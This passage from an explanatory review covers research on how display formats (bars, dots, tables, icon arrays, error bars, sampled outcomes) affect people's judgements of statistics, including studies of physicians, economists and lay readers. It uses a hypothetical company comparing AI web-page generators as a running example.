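|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 5.26 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Dots | 4.41 | 2.72 | 1.69 |
| Table | 4.25 | 3.01 | 1.24 |

People thought the lower amount was more likely even with the table, which has no bars to mislead them. They may have been right. Sugar intake can't go below zero, but a few people eat a great deal, so more women may fall well below the mean than well above it. The bias is therefore the extra gap that the bars produced, about 1.4 points compared with the table. Replacing the bars with dots removed about two thirds of that extra gap.

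Higher graph literacy was correlated with a larger gap only among people who saw bars, and only weakly (r = .22). Okan and colleagues suggest that weaker readers may not take in the values on the axis at all, and so can't connect the inside of the bar with a range of values. That fits the eye-tracking results, since attention to the scale also helps strong readers notice an upside-down axis. The researchers suspect that real experts, such as statisticians, would not show the bias, but they didn't test any.

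Adding error bars, which extend above and below the mean, didn't reliably reduce the bias in the first two experiments. Dots worked better, but people rated them lower. On a seven-point scale combining liking, helpfulness and trust, the sugar chart scored 4.95 with bars and 4.58 with dots.

### What people choose

The Berlin experiment gave some evidence that people may know which display suits them, which would make testing their graph literacy unnecessary. Strong graph readers rated graphics as more accessible than numbers, while weak ones rated numbers as more accessible. But both groups found the graphics more attractive, so a weak reader might choose a graph for its looks.

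*The Lure of Beauty* tested whether people pick the display they understand best. Gaissmaier and colleagues let 80 students choose between graphs and numbers after seeing a short example of each, and 50 chose graphs. Those 50 had almost the same graph literacy as the 30 who chose numbers (82% against 83%), and almost the same numeracy. They scored 69% on the knowledge questions, compared with 76.5% for those who chose numbers, yet they rated their information as more accessible. Across the whole experiment, people's ratings of accessibility were almost unrelated to how much they knew.

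Letting students choose their format didn't improve comprehension overall. Students who could choose averaged 71.7%, against 70.8% for those who were assigned one at random. Choice came with a small gain in verbatim knowledge, about five points, but the evidence that it affected verbatim and gist knowledge differently weakened when the researchers changed how they handled numeracy in the analysis.

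The lack of an overall effect is only weak evidence that people don't pick the display they understand best. Judging by the group averages, giving numbers to every weak graph reader and graphs to every strong one would have raised scores by only about four points over random assignment. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points, so it could easily have missed the benefit even if everyone had chosen perfectly. The students who chose graphs were no better at reading them than the others, which is stronger evidence.

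It is also unclear why the students chose the displays they did. Students who had a choice rated their display as more attractive, so the researchers conclude that people choose largely by attractiveness. But people often like something more once they have chosen it. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the result, since choosing didn't raise every rating, but they acknowledge their data can't settle the matter. The students also had nothing at stake, and a patient facing a real treatment might choose more carefully.

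In the Medicaid survey, tables were both the most popular format and the best understood, and people who preferred them had higher comprehension scores. Those scores combined all three formats, so people who preferred tables were better at answering the questions in general, but we can't tell whether each person did best with the format they preferred. The survey therefore doesn't contradict this experiment. People who preferred icon arrays also tended to have lower graph literacy than people who preferred tables, the opposite of what we would expect if people chose graphs because they were good at reading them.

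### Displays for a review panel

Suppose a company asks ten people to compare its two web-page generators. If everyone gets the same chart, those who are bad at reading graphs will probably learn less than they would have from a table, but giving everyone a table may mean that some of the others learn slightly less. Letting reviewers choose would please them, but some would probably pick a display they find attractive and understand badly.

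There may be no single display that most people prefer. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* reports a survey in which 858 parents and health professionals chose among seven ways of showing a risk. The most popular, an icon array of 100 people, was the favourite of only 36%.

Finding the best chart for the average reader wouldn't solve the problem either. *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) compares how accurately people judge values from different kinds of chart. The average error differed by about 2 percentage points between bar and pie charts. But people typically differed from one another by about 2 points as well, and some were more accurate with charts that most people read less accurately.

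The company could show everyone both the numbers and a chart. Guidelines for patient leaflets recommend explaining probabilities in more than one way, although Gaissmaier and colleagues warn that too many formats could overload people. The company could also test its reviewers' graph literacy. Testing patients may be too slow or awkward during a doctor's appointment, but the full scale takes only about nine minutes, which is reasonable for someone whose job is to review AI systems.

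Asking reviewers a few questions about the display they saw would probably be more useful than asking which display they prefer, because their answers would show whether they had understood it. The company could ask each reviewer which generator built more pages that scored below 3, and roughly how many. Reviewers who got this wrong could see the figures in another format before they voted.

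## Do experts judge better from statistics, from graphs or from both?

Experts, like lay people, can judge the same results differently depending on how they are displayed, and showing them both statistics and a graph doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. In one experiment, most economists who saw only the usual statistics badly underestimated how much individual outcomes vary. Hardly any of those who saw only a scatter plot did so, but about half of those who saw both did. Later experiments suggest that showing both works better when the averages and the individual outcomes appear in one chart.

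### Deciding whether to stop a trial

Researchers who run a clinical trial test the results statistically at planned points. In between, they look at the data without testing it, because every extra test raises the risk of a false alarm. If one treatment seems much better, they have to decide whether to stop the trial for an unplanned analysis or keep enrolling patients, some of whom will get the worse treatment.

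In *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, Elting, Martin and colleagues (1999) asked 34 physicians at a Texas cancer centre, all of whom conducted trials themselves, whether to stop each of four trials. The trials were presented as unrelated but had the same data, shown as a table, a stacked bar graph, a pie chart and an icon display with a block for each patient. One treatment had worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%, with 50 patients in one group and 60 in the other. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.002), though the displays didn't include P values, and the researchers counted stopping as the correct decision in all four cases.

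The physicians took about 35 seconds per decision with every display. They decided correctly 82% of the time with icons, 68% with the table and 56% with the pie chart. For the bar graph, Elting and colleagues report 43% in their abstract but 56% in their results. The 56% is almost certainly right, because no whole number of people out of 34 makes 43%. Only 56% also fits the overall accuracy they report for senior and junior physicians (71% and 60%, with 17 in each group).

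Icons did significantly better than pie charts or bars (P = 0.03), but not significantly better than the table (P = 0.17). The difference between icons and the table was five people. So the experiment gives some evidence that one kind of graph is better than another, but not that graphs are better than tables.

The wording of the table mattered at least as much as the choice between a table and icons. Only 47% of the physicians who saw a table of response rates (88% and 62%) stopped the trial, compared with 93% of those who saw a table of failure rates (12% and 38%). Elting and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, as the reason. The ratios may also have played a part, since 38% is more than three times 12%, while 88% is only 1.4 times 62%. The icons showed failures as well as responses, which gave them an advantage over the table of response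 rates apart from being pictures. A table with both rates would have been the fairest comparison, but nobody saw one.

A reviewer of AI systems can run into the same problem. If one system completes 88% of its tasks and another completes 62%, their failure rates are 12% and 38%, so the second fails more than three times as often. It is worth writing down both the completion rates and the failure rates before deciding.

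A more serious limitation is that stopping was always the right answer, so a physician who stopped every trial would have scored 100%. As in the vaccine experiments, we can't tell whether the icons helped physicians notice a real difference or would make any difference look alarming. Eleven physicians remarked on how large and impressive the differences were in the icon display, which fits both explanations. Elting and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test for overreaction. They also say that continuing a trial wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some investigators make it a rule never to act on a single look at the data.

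None of the physicians preferred the icons, and eight voiced considerable contempt for them. Twenty-one preferred the table, which may not have harmed their decisions much, because the advantage of icons over tables is uncertain. But the other 13 preferred bars or pie charts, which did worst. Six physicians volunteered that the data in the four trials differed too much for a comparison of the displays to mean anything.

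### What economists overlook in a regression

The physicians could see the numbers they needed, but economists reading a journal article often have to work out the number that matters because the article doesn't report it.

Much of empirical economics relies on regression, which estimates how much an outcome Y changes on average when another quantity X goes up by one. Economists usually report this slope with its standard error, and often R², the share of the variation in Y that X accounts for. They seldom report the residual spread, which is how far individual outcomes typically fall from the regression line. *Econometrics and decision making* (Soyer and Hogarth, 2010) examined 111 articles with linear regressions from four leading economics journals. Only 10 gave the residual spread, and 42 had a scatter plot that would have shown it.

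Soyer and Hogarth sent academic economists the results of an invented regression in which X was a costly choice and Y the resulting payoff. The regression had 1,000 observations, a slope of 1.001 (standard error 0.033), a constant of 0.32 and an R² of 0.50. The standard deviation of Y was 40.78. They first asked how large X must be for someone to have a 95% chance of a payoff above zero.

X has to be about 47 for the payoff Y to have a 95% chance of being above zero. The expected payoff is 0.32 + 1.001X, but an R² of 0.50 means that X leaves half the variance of Y unexplained. Individual payoffs therefore vary around the line with a standard deviation of 40.78 × √0.5, or about 28.8. In a normal distribution, 95% of outcomes are above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected payoff has to be at least 1.645 × 28.8, or about 47.4, which requires an X of about 47. Readers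 who rely on the coefficient's small standard error may conclude that almost any positive X is enough, but the standard error measures only the uncertainty about the average effect.

Of the economists who got the usual statistics, 72% answered below 10, but an X of 10 gives only about a 64% chance of a positive payoff.

The second question asked how large X must be for a 95% chance of doing better than someone whose X is zero. Both people's luck matters here, so the relevant spread is √(29² + 29²), or 41, and the answer rises to about 67. The third question gave the 95% confidence interval for the slope, 0.936 to 1.067, and asked for the chance that a person with an X of 1 would get a payoff above 0.936. The right answer is 51%, because the gap between 0.936 and the expected payoff of about 1.3 is tiny compared with a spread of 29. But 60% of the economists put the chance above 80%. They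 seem to have treated an interval for the average effect as one for individual payoffs.

Soyer and Hogarth gave some economists only the statistics, others the statistics with a scatter plot and the residual spread, and others only the scatter plot. They also varied the amount of noise, so that R² was either 0.50 or 0.25 for each display. The table shows how many economists gave answers that largely or entirely ignored the residual spread.

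| Answer | R² | Statistics only | Statistics, plot and residual spread | Plot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X below 10 is enough for a positive payoff | 0.50 | 72% | 61% | 3% |
| | 0.25 | 67% | 41% | 7% |
| X below 10 is enough to beat someone with X = 0 | 0.50 | 68% | 67% | 3% |
| | 0.25 | 70% | 47% | 15% |
| Chance of a payoff above the slope's lower limit is over 80% | 0.50 | 60% | 63% | 9% |
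| | 0.25 | 63% | 49% | 7% |

The middle display gave the most surprising result. It included the residual spread, so these economists didn't have to calculate it, but about half still answered as though there were no spread.

In the published version, *The illusion of predictability* (2012), Soyer and Hogarth write that adding graphs did not improve the inference. That seems too strong for the noisier data. When R² was 0.25, errors fell on all three questions, and 21 of the 38 economists who also had graphs gave accurate answers overall, compared with 13 of the 45 who had only the statistics. Perhaps a very scattered plot is harder to overlook. The printed residual spread may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

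The 3% for the plot alone is the share of economists who answered below 10, so someone who answered 25 would not count as wrong. Still, Soyer and Hogarth found this group's answers much more accurate overall, although the group spent only about six minutes on the survey, compared with about eleven for those who had just the statistics. Most of the economists who saw only the plot complained that they didn't have enough information and could only guess.

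Guessing worked because a reader can answer the first question by finding where on the plot's horizontal axis nearly all the points are above zero. The same plot would be a poor way to find out whether the slope is 1.00 or 1.05. So the result doesn't show that experts should do without statistics. Soyer and Hogarth would keep both statistics and graphs, and add a tool for simulating outcomes.

### How far to trust the economists' answers

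Soyer and Hogarth invited 3,013 economists to take part. About a quarter opened the survey, and 257 (9%) completed it. Soyer and Hogarth say they don't know whether respondents were better or worse at statistics than non-respondents. People may also have dropped out at different rates depending on what they saw. Of the 211 people who opened a survey with only a plot, 80 finished it, compared with 90 of the 295 who opened one with only statistics. But that difference is far too small to explain a fall in errors from 72% to 3%. The low response rate casts more doubt on whether 72% of all economists would make the mistake than on whether the display matters.

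Another objection is that the questions were unusual. In their articles, economists mostly test whether a variable has an effect, and they may be good at judging that. Soyer and Hogarth reply that anyone who uses the results to make a decision needs to know the chance of reaching a given outcome, and that the economists had unlimited time and could use computers and textbooks. A further objection is that Soyer and Hogarth offered no reward for correct answers. This probably matters less, because rewards usually make people try harder without making them more accurate on average.

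The economists did well on a fourth question, which asked for the chance that someone with an X of 1 would get more than 1.001. Between 84% and 93% correctly said about 50%, whichever display they saw. Soyer and Hogarth take this as a sign that the economists were paying attention. But it doesn't show whether they understood the residual spread, since someone who thought only about the uncertainty in the slope would also have answered 50%.

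Among the economists who had statistics, with or without a plot, accuracy was unrelated to academic rank or to how often they used regression. Specialised training seems to have helped more, since 25 of 49 econometricians and 7 of 11 statisticians answered accurately, compared with 35% of the whole group. In the trial experiment, senior physicians did only slightly better than their juniors, and the difference wasn't significant.

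In *Illusions in Regression Analysis*, a commentary on the economists' survey, the forecasting researcher Armstrong (2011) agrees with Soyer and Hogarth but goes further: he would drop the usual test statistics and R² altogether and judge models by how well they predict new data. He also repeats a common recommendation to use confidence intervals instead of significance tests. As evidence, he cites an experiment described by Cumming, in which researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine interpreted a set of results. Of the 55 who relied on significance, 40% reached the correct conclusion, compared with 95% of the 57 who thought in terms of intervals. Part of this difference may be due to training, if better-trained researchers are more likely to think in intervals. The economists' answers to the third survey question also show that intervals can cause a mistake of their own.

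### Precise averages and variable outcomes

That mistake is to confuse inferential uncertainty (how precisely we know an average) with outcome variability (how widely individual results spread around it). As with the web-page scores, more data reduces only inferential uncertainty. Error bars can show either.

Readers can't always tell whether error bars show standard deviations or standard errors. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, cite a review of articles that *Nature Methods* published in 2012. The error bars showed a standard error in 49% of cases and a standard deviation in 42%, and were left unspecified in 5%. With 400 observations, a bar of one standard deviation is twenty times as long as a bar of one standard error. Researchers also make mistakes when they know what the bars represent. *Revealing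 undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* cites a survey in which 31.5% of published authors misjudged statistical significance from confidence intervals or standard errors.

Hofman and colleagues tested how the choice of error bar affects lay readers. They asked American internet users to imagine sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". An ordinary boulder slid 100 metres on average, and players could rent a special one that averaged 104. Individual slides had a standard deviation of about 15 metres with either boulder, so the special boulder would raise a player's chance of winning from 50% to only 57%. A player who wanted the highest expected winnings would therefore pay at most 7% of the prize, or 17.5 Ice Dollars, to rent it.

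Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals, which span the plausible values of each average. With 1,000 slides per boulder, these were about two metres wide and far from overlapping. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides. These were about 60 metres wide and overlapped almost completely. People who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time and offered $80 for it. Those who saw prediction intervals put the chance at 67% and offered $50, which was still too much but closer to the right amount.

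In theory, readers of the first chart could have worked out the spread of individual slides from the number of slides. Hofman and colleagues made this easier for some of them by giving both intervals in the caption. The extra text narrowed the gap between the two groups' offers from $30 to $18.

A second experiment tested whether readers could tell a small effect from a large one. It added a better boulder that averaged 116 metres and won 76% of the time. People who saw prediction intervals rated its chances of winning 10 points higher than the weaker special boulder's. People who saw confidence intervals rated them only 3 points higher, partly because many already thought the weaker one was almost sure to win. Confidence intervals therefore made people both more optimistic and less sensitive to the size of the effect.

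Experts can also overestimate a treatment's effect considerably when a chart shows only inferential uncertainty, as charts usually do. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings in charts that showed only inferential uncertainty, only outcome variability, or both, and then answered questions about how large and important the findings were. Those who saw both judged the results more accurately, while their other impressions stayed about the same on average. So researchers who plot their individual data points probably needn't fear that readers will dismiss the finding.

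One of the findings came from psychology. The statistics blog post *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (Eckles, 2023) quotes the original result, which was that people who had played a violent video game gave an opponent longer blasts of noise than people who had played a peaceful one. The means were 6.81 and 6.65 on a logarithmic scale. The variance within groups was 0.27, so the standard deviation within groups was about 0.52, more than three times the difference between the means. If the scores are roughly normal, a random player of the violent game would be more aggressive than a random player of the peaceful one about 59% of the time. With 400 people in each group, though, the standard error of each mean would be only 0.026, and a chart of the two averages would show a wide gap.

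Eckles also points out that the original evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.03, for one of several measures). Readers of a real study may have to ask whether there is any effect at all before considering how much people vary.

### Two AI systems with clearly different scores

Suppose the company from earlier sections tests two more web-page generators, E and F, on 400 pages each. E averages 8.0 and F averages 7.6. As with B, each generator's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and each average has a standard error of 0.1.

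E is clearly better than F on average. The difference of 0.4 has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, so it is nearly three standard errors from zero. On a chart with 95% confidence intervals, E's interval would run from 7.8 to 8.2 and F's from 7.4 to 7.8. A reviewer who saw that chart could easily conclude that E's pages are nearly always better.

But suppose the reviewer picks one page from each generator at random. The difference between their scores averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8. Zero is only 0.14 standard deviations below that average, so under a normal model E's page would score higher about 56% of the time. The model is only approximate, because scores stop at 10 and whole-number scores would often tie, but the real figure would probably still be much closer to 50% than the chart suggests.

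Whether this should change the company's choice depends on how many pages it needs. If it will publish thousands and cares about their average quality, it should choose E, other things being equal, because the average of 100 new pages from E would beat the average of 100 from F about 92% of the time. Someone who needs a single page has much less reason to pay extra for E. Eckles similarly argues that the usual theory of choosing between medical or social treatments doesn't obviously require us to consider the spread of outcomes. A reviewer who knows that a page from E beats a page from F only 56% of the time might wrongly dismiss a difference that would add up over thousands of pages.

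The 56% also comes from comparing pages built for different requests. Statisticians call this figure the probability of superiority, and people often misread it as the chance that a treatment would help a given person. Eckles objects to that reading because the figure depends only on the distribution of scores in each group, not on how the same person would score in each.

Suppose that some requests are harder than others, and that generator E scores exactly 0.4 higher than generator F on every one. E would win every comparison on the same request, but a random page from E would beat a random page from F only 56% of the time. More realistically, if the two generators' scores on the same request had a correlation of 0.9, E would win about 67% of the matched comparisons. So the company should give both generators the same requests and compare the pages in pairs.

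Counting wins can mislead even when the pages are compared on the same requests. Eckles borrows an example from the statistician David Hand that also applies to web pages. Suppose that on three requests F scores 5, 1 and 3, and E scores 0, 2 and 4. E wins two of the three, but F has the higher average (3 against 2) because E's one loss is so large. If we pair the pages at random instead, E wins only a third of the time. To choose between them, the company has to decide how bad a page that scores 0 is, and a count of wins doesn't take that into account.

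### When readers use the second display

Adding outcome variability to a chart of averages helped the experts in Zhang and colleagues' study, but many of the economists in Soyer and Hogarth's study ignored a plot that showed much the same thing. The layout may be one reason for the difference. The economists got the plot separately from a table that already seemed to contain an answer, so they had little reason to look further. Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting the individual data points alongside the averages, where a reader who compares the averages can hardly avoid seeing how much the points overlap. The boulder experiment fits this explanation too, because its caption gave the missing information in a place readers could skip.

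No one has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments differed in other ways. For instance, the economists had to calculate a probability from a regression, while Zhang and colleagues' participants judged the difference between two groups. A good test would ask experts the same questions about the same averages and data points, shown in either one chart or two.

A graph also has to show the quantity the reader needs. A bar chart of E's and F's averages would repeat the table and leave out the spread, and adding confidence intervals might make the reviewer even more certain that E's pages are nearly always better. Hofman and colleagues kept the confidence intervals but extended the vertical axis to cover the whole range of individual slides. This made the difference between the boulders look smaller, and people offered 70 dollars for the special boulder, compared with 88 on the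 ordinary axis and 52 with prediction intervals. The extended axis hinted at the spread, but less clearly than drawing it would have.

Some displays of uncertainty are hard to read even when they contain the right information. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study in which teachers saw the uncertainty in test scores as blur or shades of colour. Most found these displays confusing, and the displays either didn't affect their decisions or led them to misinterpret the uncertainty.

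Plotting every score also stops working when there are too many. Eckles often has at least 100,000 observations, and a reader of the same post complains that even a plot of 800 people turns into a smear. For generators E and F, the company could instead draw one histogram above the other on the same scale and mark each average with a line. It could then ask reviewers how often a page from E would beat a page from F built for a different request. Reviewers can't work that out from the averages alone, so they would have to look at the histograms.

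## What changes when people see individual cases instead of a summary?

People who look at individual cases tend to act as if rare events were rarer than they are, largely because they see too few cases for the rare events to turn up. People who read a probability tend to act as if rare events were more common than they are. A computer simulation can help by producing as many cases as people want to see, but a few striking stories can lead people to discount much better statistics. How useful cases are therefore depends on how many there are and who picked them.

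### Reading a chance or drawing outcomes

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to explain why doctors and patients may disagree about a risk. The doctor knows the same figures but also remembers other vaccinated children. A doctor who has vaccinated 500 children has about a 96% chance of having seen no seizures among them and a 61% chance of having seen no high fevers. The parent makes a decision from description, while the doctor's judgement is partly a decision from experience.

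Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose one gamble from each of several pairs. Half of the students read each gamble's possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each click drew one payoff at random from the gamble behind that button. They could make as many free practice draws as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each student saw three of the six pairs.

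| Gamble with the higher average | Alternative | Chose the higher average after reading the chances | Chose the higher average after drawing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
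| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In the first row, the rare event is winning nothing, which happens one time in five. Most students who read the odds took the safe 3 points, but most of those who drew outcomes took the gamble. In the last row, the rare event is winning 32 points, and 64% of the students who read the odds chose the option with that prize, compared with 12% of those who drew outcomes.

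On average, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points. Every difference was in the direction we would expect if people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they draw outcomes, though the difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. "Weight" here means how much an event affects someone's choice. Someone may know that an event happens 10% of the time and still choose as if it never did.

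In *Decisions from Experience*, Lejarraga, Pachur and colleagues found the same kind of gap when the outcomes were side effects of medicines rather than money.

### Too few draws

The students who drew outcomes made a median of 15 draws, or about seven per button. If a prize has a 10% chance of appearing on each draw, almost half of all seven-draw samples will miss it (0.9^7 = 0.48). Of the 25 students who faced a gamble with a 10% chance of 32 points, 18 never saw the prize.

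Even when people draw more times, they are more likely to see a rare event too few times than too many. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw, so the expected number of occurrences is two. About 285 people will see the event exactly twice and 323 will see it more often, but 392 will see it once or not at all. The average across all 1,000 people is still about right, but each person sees only their own sample.

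The students' choices followed what they had seen. When a gamble offered a rare good outcome, they chose it 58% of the time if they had seen that outcome at least as often as expected, and 23% of the time if they had seen it less often.

Overall, 78% of the samples contained the rare event less often than expected, which is suspiciously high. In the two pairs with an 80% chance of winning or losing 4, 49 of the 50 samples fell short, compared with 68 of the 100 samples in the other four pairs. With fair draws, no more than about two thirds of the samples in those two pairs should have fallen short, unless many students drew only once. A fault in the program or the records may therefore have exaggerated the effect in those two pairs, one of which produced the result of 88% against 36%.

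But the general result doesn't depend on those two pairs. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled 80 sets of data in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after drawing outcomes, and compared these with about 31,000 choices by people who had read descriptions. The gap was 9.7 percentage points when they counted choices for or against the option with the rare event, and 13.4 points when they counted choices that matched prospect theory, a standard model in which people give small probabilities too much weight.

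These averages combine types of choice with very different gaps. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but when both were risky, it almost disappeared on the simpler measure and was considerably smaller on the other.

People in the pooled experiments drew a median of 20 outcomes when they could decide when to stop. In 36% of cases, at least one possible outcome never appeared. Competition can make people stop much sooner. In an experiment by Phillips and colleagues, people typically made one draw when they were competing and 18 when they weren't.

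People may stop early partly because small samples make the options look more different than they are. The average of a few draws varies a lot, so the averages of two small samples are often far apart even when the gambles are nearly equal. Wulff and colleagues found that the median difference between two options' values was 19% of the larger value for people who read descriptions, but about 40% for people who drew outcomes. A reviewer who looks at a few pages from each of two web-page generators could find the choice easy for the same reason.

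### When the sample is accurate

If small samples explain the whole gap, people may be responding sensibly to misleading evidence. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) attributes this objection to Fox and Hadar (2006). Someone who never sees a prize of 32 has no reason to choose the gamble that offers it, so we don't need a special psychology of experience to explain why they turn it down.

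Researchers have tested this by making the sampled frequencies match the true chances. Some required people to draw 100 times, and others dealt outcomes without replacement, like cards from a pack, so everyone saw the right proportions by the end. Wulff and colleagues list gaps from such experiments ranging from 3.5 to 26.1 percentage points, with a weighted average of 14.8.

Some of these methods can hide a gap or create new differences. In one, researchers give a second person a written description of exactly what the first person drew. If the first person never saw the prize of 32, the second chooses between "0 for sure" and "3 for sure". Both people will take the 3, so the gap disappears for a trivial reason. Forcing people to make 100 draws has a different drawback, because they no longer decide when to stop.

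Wulff and colleagues therefore also searched their pooled data for choices in which the sampled frequencies happened to be within a tenth of the true ones, and found 3,681. Six of the gambling problems had enough of these choices to examine separately, and five of the six still showed a gap in the usual direction. This evidence is imperfect because people who draw more often are more likely to get an accurate sample, and they may differ in other ways too. But it is consistent with the experimental evidence that small samples are a major cause of the gap and not the only one. We can't reliably estimate what percentage of the gap each cause explains, because the experiments used different problems and the gap depends heavily on the problem.

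Memory might explain some of what remains. In the original experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted the final choice better than the first half did (75% against 59%). A rare event is less likely to appear in the latest draws than in the full set, so people who rely on the latest draws will tend to neglect it. But of 21 other experiments that looked for a stronger effect of later draws, ten found it, nine didn't, and two found that early draws mattered more.

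The effect also depended on whether people could choose when to stop drawing. This suggests a different explanation. People may stop once the latest draws have made one option look better, so those draws would agree with the choice even if people gave every draw equal weight.

Bohren, Hascher and colleagues provide stronger evidence that attention and memory matter. They compared people who saw all the possible outcomes together, as on a chart of a share's past returns, with people who sampled them one at a time. The two groups' preferences differed by 40 percentage points. By manipulating attention and memory, the researchers could eliminate this difference or even reverse it.

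Certainty is another possible cause of the gap. Someone who reads "3 points for sure" knows that nothing else can happen, but after drawing a 3 seven times, a person can only suspect it. In the experiments in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, the gap for likely outcomes was pronounced among people who had already seen gambles that could pay nothing and disappeared among people who hadn't.

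This may partly explain why the gap is largest when one option is certain. It can't be the full explanation, because people who doubt that the 3 points are safe should find a 10% chance of 32 points more attractive by comparison, but Hertwig and colleagues' students found it less attractive.

### Simulated experience

In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) tested whether seeing simulated outcomes, which a computer can produce much faster than life does, helps people estimate probabilities they find hard to work out. They distinguished "kind" experience, which represents the real chances fairly, from "wicked" experience, which misleads. Kind experience might be better than a description that people don't know how to interpret.

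The first experiment used seven well-known probability puzzles. The Monty Hall problem is a famous puzzle of this kind. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, though many people think it makes no difference. It is easy to go wrong when working out these odds, but someone who simulates 60 games and always switches only has to count the wins, which will come to about 40.

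Hogarth and Soyer asked people with different amounts of statistical training to make estimates with and without simulated outcomes. Even those with no training made accurate estimates after seeing the simulations, and many preferred the simulations to the usual presentation.

In their second experiment, people made investment decisions from a regression, a task like the one that misled many economists. In the economists' version, a person who simulated 100 payoffs at X = 10 would see about 36 losses, and would find it hard to keep believing that an X of 10 was nearly sure to pay off. In the investment experiment too, people without statistical training estimated the probabilities accurately after using the simulation.

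These results are compatible with the work on rare events, because Hertwig and colleagues measured which gamble people chose, while Hogarth and Soyer measured how well people estimated a probability. People using a simulation could still misjudge the probability of a one-in-1,000 event if they stopped after 20 draws.

A simulation also can't show anything its model leaves out. It draws outcomes from an existing regression or set of rules, so, like a chart, it restates what is known. If the company simulated scores for generator B from its bar chart, reviewers would get a good sense of how often B builds a bad page, but they wouldn't find out that the menu covers the text.

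### Showing all the outcomes at once

Hilbig and Glöckner proposed a display that seems to combine the advantages of cases and summaries. Their "open sampling" format shows a gamble as a ten-by-ten grid of raffle tickets, each marked with its payoff. The tickets are in random order, so anyone glancing across the grid should see a fairly representative sample. In their two experiments, people who saw the grid chose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often, though the improvement was statistically significant in only one.

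In *Revisiting the Open Sampling format*, Tiede, Henninger and Kieslich (2021) tried to repeat this result in five studies with 1,575 people. Three of the studies also included a grid with equal payoffs grouped together. The table shows how often people chose the gamble with the higher average payoff.

| Study | Table of chances | Tickets in random order | Tickets grouped by payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
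| 1a | 78% | 77% | not tested |
| 1b | 77% | 75% | not tested |
| 2a | 66% | 64% | 72% |
| 2b | 63% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The scrambled grid didn't improve choices in any of the five studies, but it saved time. In the first study, people took about 7 seconds per choice with the grid and 14 with the table. Grouping the tickets improved choices in all three studies that tried it, which Tiede and colleagues had not expected. Neither grid reliably helped people with low numeracy more than it helped others.

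Like an icon array, each grid shows only the chances already in the table. Grouping the outcomes spares people most of the counting they would have to do with the scrambled grid. Showing a percentage as separate outcomes therefore isn't enough to improve a choice. Arranging the outcomes so that people can compare them seems to matter more.

Random placement may still help people understand what chance means, if the display then groups the icons together. Witteman, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues (2014), in *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics*, showed 3,630 American adults their own estimated ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke. In some versions of the icon array, the affected squares appeared one by one in random places and then settled into a block.

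People who saw this animation formed impressions of their risk that were closer to the estimates, but they also had weaker intentions to live healthily.

Other versions added a small figure representing the participant to the array. The figure made the risk seem larger, especially to people who didn't know anyone who had died of heart disease or a stroke. For people who did, knowing of a real case may already have had the same effect.

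### When a story competes with a statistic

Suppose 1,000 patients have had an operation and 750 recovered. One more patient who didn't recover lowers the recovery rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so hearing that patient's story should hardly change anyone's estimate. But the story is much easier to picture than the 750 recoveries, and Witteman and colleagues note that people respond more to risks that they can easily call to mind or that stir strong emotions.

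Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, tested whether a pictograph (also called an icon array) could reduce the influence of anecdotes. Prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at Detroit's airport imagined that they had angina and chose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery. They saw each treatment's cure rate and read stories by invented patients. The share of successful stories matched the cure rates for only some participants.

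When the cure rates were given in ordinary prose, 41% of participants chose surgery after reading representative stories, but only 20% did after reading unrepresentative ones, even though both groups saw the same rates. When participants got a pictograph of the rates and a quiz about them, the figures were 38% and 44%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

A second study tested the effects of the pictograph and the quiz separately. The quiz made no difference (27% chose surgery with it and 28% without). With a pictograph, 40% chose surgery, compared with 27% without one. The paper reports a p-value of less than 0.001 for this difference, but its test statistic implies about 0.01. The effect is still unlikely to be chance.

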